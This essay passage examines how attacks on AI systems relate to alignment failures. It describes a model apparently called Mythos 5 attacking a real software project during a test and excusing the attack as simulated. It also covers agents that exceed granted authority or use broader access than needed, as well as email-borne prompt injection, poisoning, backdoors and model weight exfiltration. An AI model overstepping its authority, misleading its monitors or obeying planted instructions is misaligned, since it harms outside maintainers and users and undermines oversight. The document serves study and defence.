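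No outsider had hijacked the agent. The Institute had asked for an attack inside a test, deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and it acknowledged that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. For Anthropic and the Institute, this was an alignment failure because the model did something neither had intended. The maintainer faced a security problem, since an unauthorised stranger was trying to plant harmful code, and it made no practical difference that the stranger was an AI.

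In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to examine a possible defence of the model, that it thought everything was part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

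These simulations are hard to interpret because the model was right that no real person was at risk, even if its reasons were bad, whereas in the original incident it was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one. Otherwise a model could explain away any bad result. Its explanation might also mislead someone monitoring its reasoning during real use.

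The incident is evidence against treating security only as protection from outsiders. The Institute's test system needed a barrier against its own agent. Separating the agent from the internet would have protected the maintainer regardless of what the agent believed.

### Good intentions and obedience to strangers

Christiano later defined alignment more narrowly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want. By this definition, a system can be aligned and still insecure.

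An AI office assistant might forward a contract to a stranger because of a command in an email. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can mistake such text for a request from its user. If it makes that mistake, the assistant is trying to serve the user but is wrong about who wrote the command, like an honest employee who follows a forged letter from the manager.

A system can also be misaligned even if it is secure against outsiders. A model that secretly favours one politician might resist every prompt injection, because being redirected would interfere with favouring that politician. Making the model more resistant to outsiders wouldn't make it serve its users better, and might make it harder to correct.

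Two papers from 2026 try to describe both kinds of failure in the same terms. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that prompt injection is a failure of authority, not just another security bug, because the system can't reliably keep track of whose instructions count. They group it with reward hacking under "control integrity", which means that permissions and limits on action hold up under both attack and the pressure of training. Their article proposes a framework and reports no new experiments.

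Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give a more formal version. They separate harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon, from harmful actions. Anyone can judge the content by reading it. But a command to delete a user's account may be harmless or disastrous, depending on who asked for it and whether that person had the right to. If A is the authority the user has granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, the agent has gone too far when

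auth(a) ⊄ A

In other words, the action uses some power that is not in the set the user granted. Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it does what the user wants, stays within A, and is free of an attacker's influence. Cases described earlier show that the last two conditions can fail separately:

| | No outsider influenced the action | An outsider influenced the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the granted authority | An assistant summarises the user's mail as asked | Altered meeting notes make an assistant send Bob the wrong document, one he may already open |
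| Beyond the granted authority | Mythos 5 attacks a real software project | An email makes an assistant send a contract to a stranger |

Li and Zhao argue that training a model to refuse suspicious requests can't solve this problem, because a model can't tell from the words of a request who has authority. In a study they cite, an agent received text from an outside source with a request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. An ordinary model refused, but a version trained to resist prompt injection carried out such attacks 78% of the time, apparently because the text contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger.

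In another cited study, which involved no attacker, leading models used only the access a task needed on fewer than 15% of requests. One reason was that the broadest tool was often the easiest to use, because it required little or no input, while narrow tools required the agent to name a folder or an account.

Li and Zhao overstate the case when they conclude from this evidence that training can't make an agent's actions safe at all. A user often states the limits in the request, as Summer Yue did when she told OpenClaw to suggest deletions and wait for approval, so a model can see at least part of A. Training agents to check each action against the user's request also sharply reduced successful hijackings in work by He and colleagues. But a model that usually respects a stated limit isn't guaranteed to do so every time, so Li and Zhao have a stronger case for recommending that separate software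 compare each action with the permissions the user has granted.

### Limits that ignore intentions

Software that limits what an agent can do doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so the same limits hold whether the agent is hijacked, mistaken or disloyal. This is the strongest practical argument for treating attacks and alignment failures together, even if their causes differ.

Formal proof may also offer a partial answer to Dai, who worried about attackers smarter than the defender. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* reports an argument by Christine Peterson and her co-authors that a formally proven security property doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Their example is seL4, the core of an operating system. If a proof shows that a program can't read a certain file through that system, a cleverer program can't read it that way either. But the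 proof covers only the property someone wrote down, and Dai's worry still applies when that property is something like "does nothing catastrophic".

The agent's intentions still matter in whatever the limits allow it to do. A well-meaning assistant can help its defenders, for example by reporting a suspicious email or asking for confirmation before an unusual payment. A misaligned one might stay silent or do harm through individually permitted actions. Better filtering of incoming text would help the well-meaning assistant but do little about the misaligned one.

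Attacks and alignment failures also put different demands on the software that enforces an agent's limits. Someone who attacks by email usually can't see that software and can act only through the agent's response to the message. A misaligned agent runs under the software every day and may be able to test it repeatedly. A developer who expects only outside attackers may therefore build software that stops hijacked agents but not an agent that is looking for a way around it.

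## What followed from treating the problem as security

A year after the 2015 warning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda, separated accidents from attacks. It covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might disable its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess.

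"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems: side effects, reward hacking, goals that are impractical to check often, dangerous experiments during learning, and situations unlike the training data. It mentioned security in one line near the end, in a list of related topics such as privacy and fairness. A footnote distinguished security problems, such as a criminal fooling a legitimate face recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training an AI to break into websites.

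That line cited six works, including Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper and a 2015 paper on choosing the most damaging training data. The citations gave readers a way to find existing research on attacks, which the 2015 article had not.

Several of these accidents have a hostile version. A robot is just as blind when a thief covers its camera as when it covers the camera itself. Amodei and colleagues blamed some accidents on "poorly curated training data", which could also describe poisoned data, except that someone has corrupted it on purpose. But researchers who test only for accidents can miss the hostile version. A speech recogniser that copes with a noisy street may still fail on noise that an attacker has designed.

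*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) returned attacks to the safety research agenda. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also worked on this one. The 2021 agenda has four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which concerns the setting in which people use AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that the earlier agenda concentrates on alignment and robustness, while the later one adds monitoring and systemic effects.

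Attacks come up in all four parts. Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped adversaries with rare natural events and suggested that preparing a system for the worst attacks might also prepare it for freak accidents. Under systemic safety, they warned that attackers could take control of an AI through flaws in ordinary software, which was the most conventional part of the 2015 warning.

The agenda treats backdoors as a monitoring problem. In one of its examples, a face recognition system opens a door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The agenda groups backdoors with abilities that appear in a model without anyone planting them, because in both cases the developer doesn't know what the model can do. It also suggests planting hidden behaviour to test detection methods, which is how researchers later tested backdoor scanners.

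The alignment section makes the closest connection to security. Before FAR.AI made a similar argument, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a system trained to maximise a learned reward will exploit errors in that reward, so reward models must withstand attack even if no attacker exists. By 2021, a leading safety agenda treated security as part of its subject.

### What Dietterich and Horvitz said later

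Dietterich also moved towards treating attacks and accidents together. He gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016 and published it in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He listed cyberattacks among the things an AI system should withstand, along with users' mistakes, badly specified goals, incorrect models and events that a model leaves out. Most of the address was about the last two. Robust optimisation, one of the methods he recommended, chooses the plan that does best in the worst case within set limits. Adversarial training uses the same idea, with an attacker supplying the worst case.

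In January 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI algorithms were "no different from other software" in their vulnerability to attack. Horvitz returned to the subject in May 2022, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Horvitz, 2022), gave the "special vulnerabilities" of AI their own section.

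Some of that section still concerns ordinary software. Horvitz told the senators that a popular program for building neural networks had 201 conventional security flaws in 2021, and that developers rarely tracked changes to training data the way they track changes to code. He then described four kinds of attack specific to AI: adversarial examples, data poisoning, stealing a model, and reconstructing the private data used to train it. The 2015 warning had covered tampering with a system's preferences, which he now left out, but not adversarial examples.

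He also gave examples from outside the laboratory. A group allegedly inside the Chinese government had added random characters to the ends of tweets so that Twitter's spam filter wouldn't recognise them as copies. Researchers had got the WannaCry ransomware past a machine-learning virus detector by attaching harmless code from a game, much as spammers had once added innocent words to their messages.

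Horvitz said that protecting AI from such attacks had been "largely an afterthought". He cited a 2020 Microsoft survey which found that organisations had few tools for the job and were often unaware of the threat. The survey covered only 28 organisations, and Microsoft sells security products. But the testimony suggests that the 2015 warning had led to little protection in its first seven years, even though research on attacks had grown enormously. Horvitz recommended security reviews of government AI projects, checks for tampering with data or models, and closer cooperation between AI developers and security teams.

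### What security practice contributed

Security specialists routinely catalogue attacks, and they did the same for AI. Horvitz described a catalogue that Microsoft built with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and 16 other organisations. The catalogue, now called MITRE ATLAS, sorts attackers' techniques by purpose, as MITRE's older catalogue of network intrusions does, and includes case studies of attacks on commercial systems.

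NIST's 2025 report gives each type of attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A company can use the codes to state exactly which attacks it has tested for. The codes don't make the test results comparable, though. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

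Another practice borrowed from security is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a company about a flaw and give it time to respond before they publish. A disclosure of this kind led Microsoft to fix EchoLeak, and one from Carlini and colleagues led image collections to adopt file checks. The process works less well if the company doesn't accept that it has a flaw, as with AgentCore's default role, which AWS took months to narrow.

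The most valuable idea borrowed from security was probably the rule that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Without it, developers might still rely on the many defences that looked nearly perfect until Athalye, Nasr and their colleagues attacked them. Vassilev and colleagues now recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it. They admit that this is slow and difficult, which helps explain why so many published tests are weak.

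Even a good test can miss attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of some unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. But that prompt may be long or hard to find, so testing is still useful. Developers can use it to find and fix the easy attacks, leaving only those that take more effort than most attackers will spend.

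### Duties in law

Of the warning's two examples, data and preferences, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names only data. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection or stored preferences, although it has a general requirement to resist outsiders who try to change how a system behaves.

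No company has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The deadlines for high-risk systems are now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the move to 2027 and 2028.

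The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before they must comply. Article 15 needs such standards more than most, because "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. It also requires qualities that can conflict. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to maximize accuracy, robustness and fairness in one system, so somebody has to decide how much of each is enough.

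Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents.

In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Developers should, among other things, record where their data came from, protect their models and prompts, test before release, and publish a way for outsiders to report flaws. The government justified a separate code by citing differences between AI and other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. This contradicts the January 2015 claim that AI was "no different". The code later became the basis for a European technical standard, which may give it more influence than its voluntary status suggests.

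### Attackers who exist only in papers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that much of the field had claimed a security purpose without asking what real attackers do. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and can change it by no more than a small amount, ε. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and didn't find a convincing one.

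They went through the examples that such papers gave and asked what a sensible attacker would do instead:

| The attacker's aim | What the papers assumed | What would be easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a car miss a stop sign | Alter the sign subtly | Knock it over or put a bag over it |
| Avoid a traffic camera fine | Alter the number plate so that software misreads it | Use a spray or cover that also defeats a human reviewer |
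| Get malware past a detector | Make small changes to an existing sample | Rewrite the program freely, as long as it still works |
| Enter a building as someone else | Wear glasses that fool the camera | Wear a disguise that also fools the guard |

Real attackers exist, but they may not need to hide their changes from people. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes.

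An attacker may succeed without altering any inputs, by trying ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs make it easier. Mądry and colleagues' network was wrong on 4.8% of ordinary colour pictures before adversarial training and 12.7% after it. An attacker would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to find a mistake before the training and about 8 after it.

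Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the network got every altered image wrong. Drawing a line across the picture in a random direction also caused errors, and half the time this took six attempts or fewer.

Part of the reply came from a co-author, Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research in 2014 and disagreed on some points. Researchers had meant small changes as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder cases. If a change is tiny, the right answer must stay the same, so a computer can mark the results without a person's help. Goodfellow thought the work still had value as basic research on how networks fail.

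He also disputed the argument about ordinary mistakes. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and carries over to other models, and the number of errors matters less. Whether to accept lower ordinary accuracy then depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall when

q > loss / (loss + gain)

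where the loss is the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs and the gain is the improvement under attack. For Mądry and colleagues' colour-picture network, the loss is 7.9 points and the gain about 45.8, if the undefended network gets everything wrong under attack. The hardened network is then better when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. This counts all mistakes equally, and a designer who fears one disastrous error might accept the trade at a much lower share.

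Later events support both sides. Gilmer and colleagues were right that defences against tiny changes wouldn't protect against much else, and nobody has reported criminals using such changes on road signs. But work on this toy problem did help attackers. Zou and colleagues adapted its gradient searches to find jailbreaks for chat models. Researchers also learned from its long record of broken defences how to test new ones.

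### Flaws that can't be patched, and failures without an attacker

Some critics think the word "security" encourages people to expect a patch. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this point about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier made it about machine learning systems in general, which they said "cannot become error-free with short code patches". A programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty line, but a model's mistake may come from millions of numbers that also contribute to its correct outputs.

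The record supports this more for flaws in models than for flaws in the software around them. Microsoft could repair the route that EchoLeak used to send data out, but another attacker could still have tried different wording on a different assistant that same week. But security also produced least privilege and systems such as CaMeL, which don't depend on patching every flaw because they assume some will remain.

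A more serious complaint is that the label leaves out failures that no attacker caused. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude these, listing "misaligned outputs" only as something an attacker brings about. That is a reasonable limit for a report on attacks, and they say that resistance to attack is neither a complete solution to AI safety nor a part of it. But a company could work through the whole list and wrongly believe it had dealt with the model's behaviour. The model that attacked a real software project during the UK's July 2026 test would have passed any check for outside interference alone.

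The law has partly avoided this gap. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems, whether or not anyone attacks them, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to limit feedback loops in which a system learns from its own biased output.

### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 both the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also said the institute's work wouldn't change.

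The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's new tasks were to work with companies on voluntary standards, to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign systems.

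NIST's report on attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, came out while AI institutes were being renamed. Its author affiliations were corrected in April 2025 because of "institutional renaming", and on the title page one author is listed at the UK AI Security Institute and another at the US AI Safety Institute.

"Security" had a wider meaning in these announcements than in 2015. Most of the dangers they list involve people using AI to harm others, which Amodei and colleagues had called abuse and treated separately from security. Attacks on AI systems were a smaller part of the new remits, and the announcements hardly mentioned systems that go wrong by themselves.

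The institute's new name doesn't seem to have stopped UK research on models that act against their developers' wishes. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its researchers also helped run the 250-document poisoning study and investigate why Mythos 5 misbehaved in the 2026 test.

The American record is less clear. CAISI's best-known work after the name change concerned security in the narrower sense. In September 2025, it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions. But alignment returned as a kind of security risk in January 2026, when CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its questions also covered models that harm security without any hostile input, because they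 exploit a badly specified goal or pursue a misaligned one. It's hard to say how much the name mattered in either country, since the US administration and its AI policy had also changed.

### Managing both together

The European Union has tried to put both kinds of failure under one set of procedures. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its "Safety and Security" chapter, developers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of losing control of a model alongside the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. They should also protect a model's weights from insiders, including employees who might steal them and the model itself, which might copy them out.

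Kasneci and Kasneci propose going further, with a framework of five layers that includes the control integrity described earlier. The other four concern whether a system represents its evidence honestly, whether it stays safe over time, whether an organisation can still find and correct its mistakes, and whether AI output is degrading the information that people and later models rely on. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that strengthening one layer can weaken another or leave it unprotected. Letting a model search documents can make its answers more accurate, but it also gives attackers a place to hide instructions. Adding a human reviewer provides little oversight if the reviewer has neither the time nor the authority to object.

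For agents, they recommend matching the check to the possible harm. Software could allow low-risk actions automatically, show a person the evidence and ask them to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for the most dangerous. It should refuse instructions if it can't establish where they came from. Each action should leave a record of the evidence behind it and the rule that permitted it, which would help an investigator work out whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals had caused the harm.

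These rules would catch some failures of every kind, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and a system that refuses whenever it is unsure will often refuse its own user. Kasneci and Kasneci offer their framework as a way to organise the problem and have not tested whether organisations that adopt it have fewer accidents or successful attacks.
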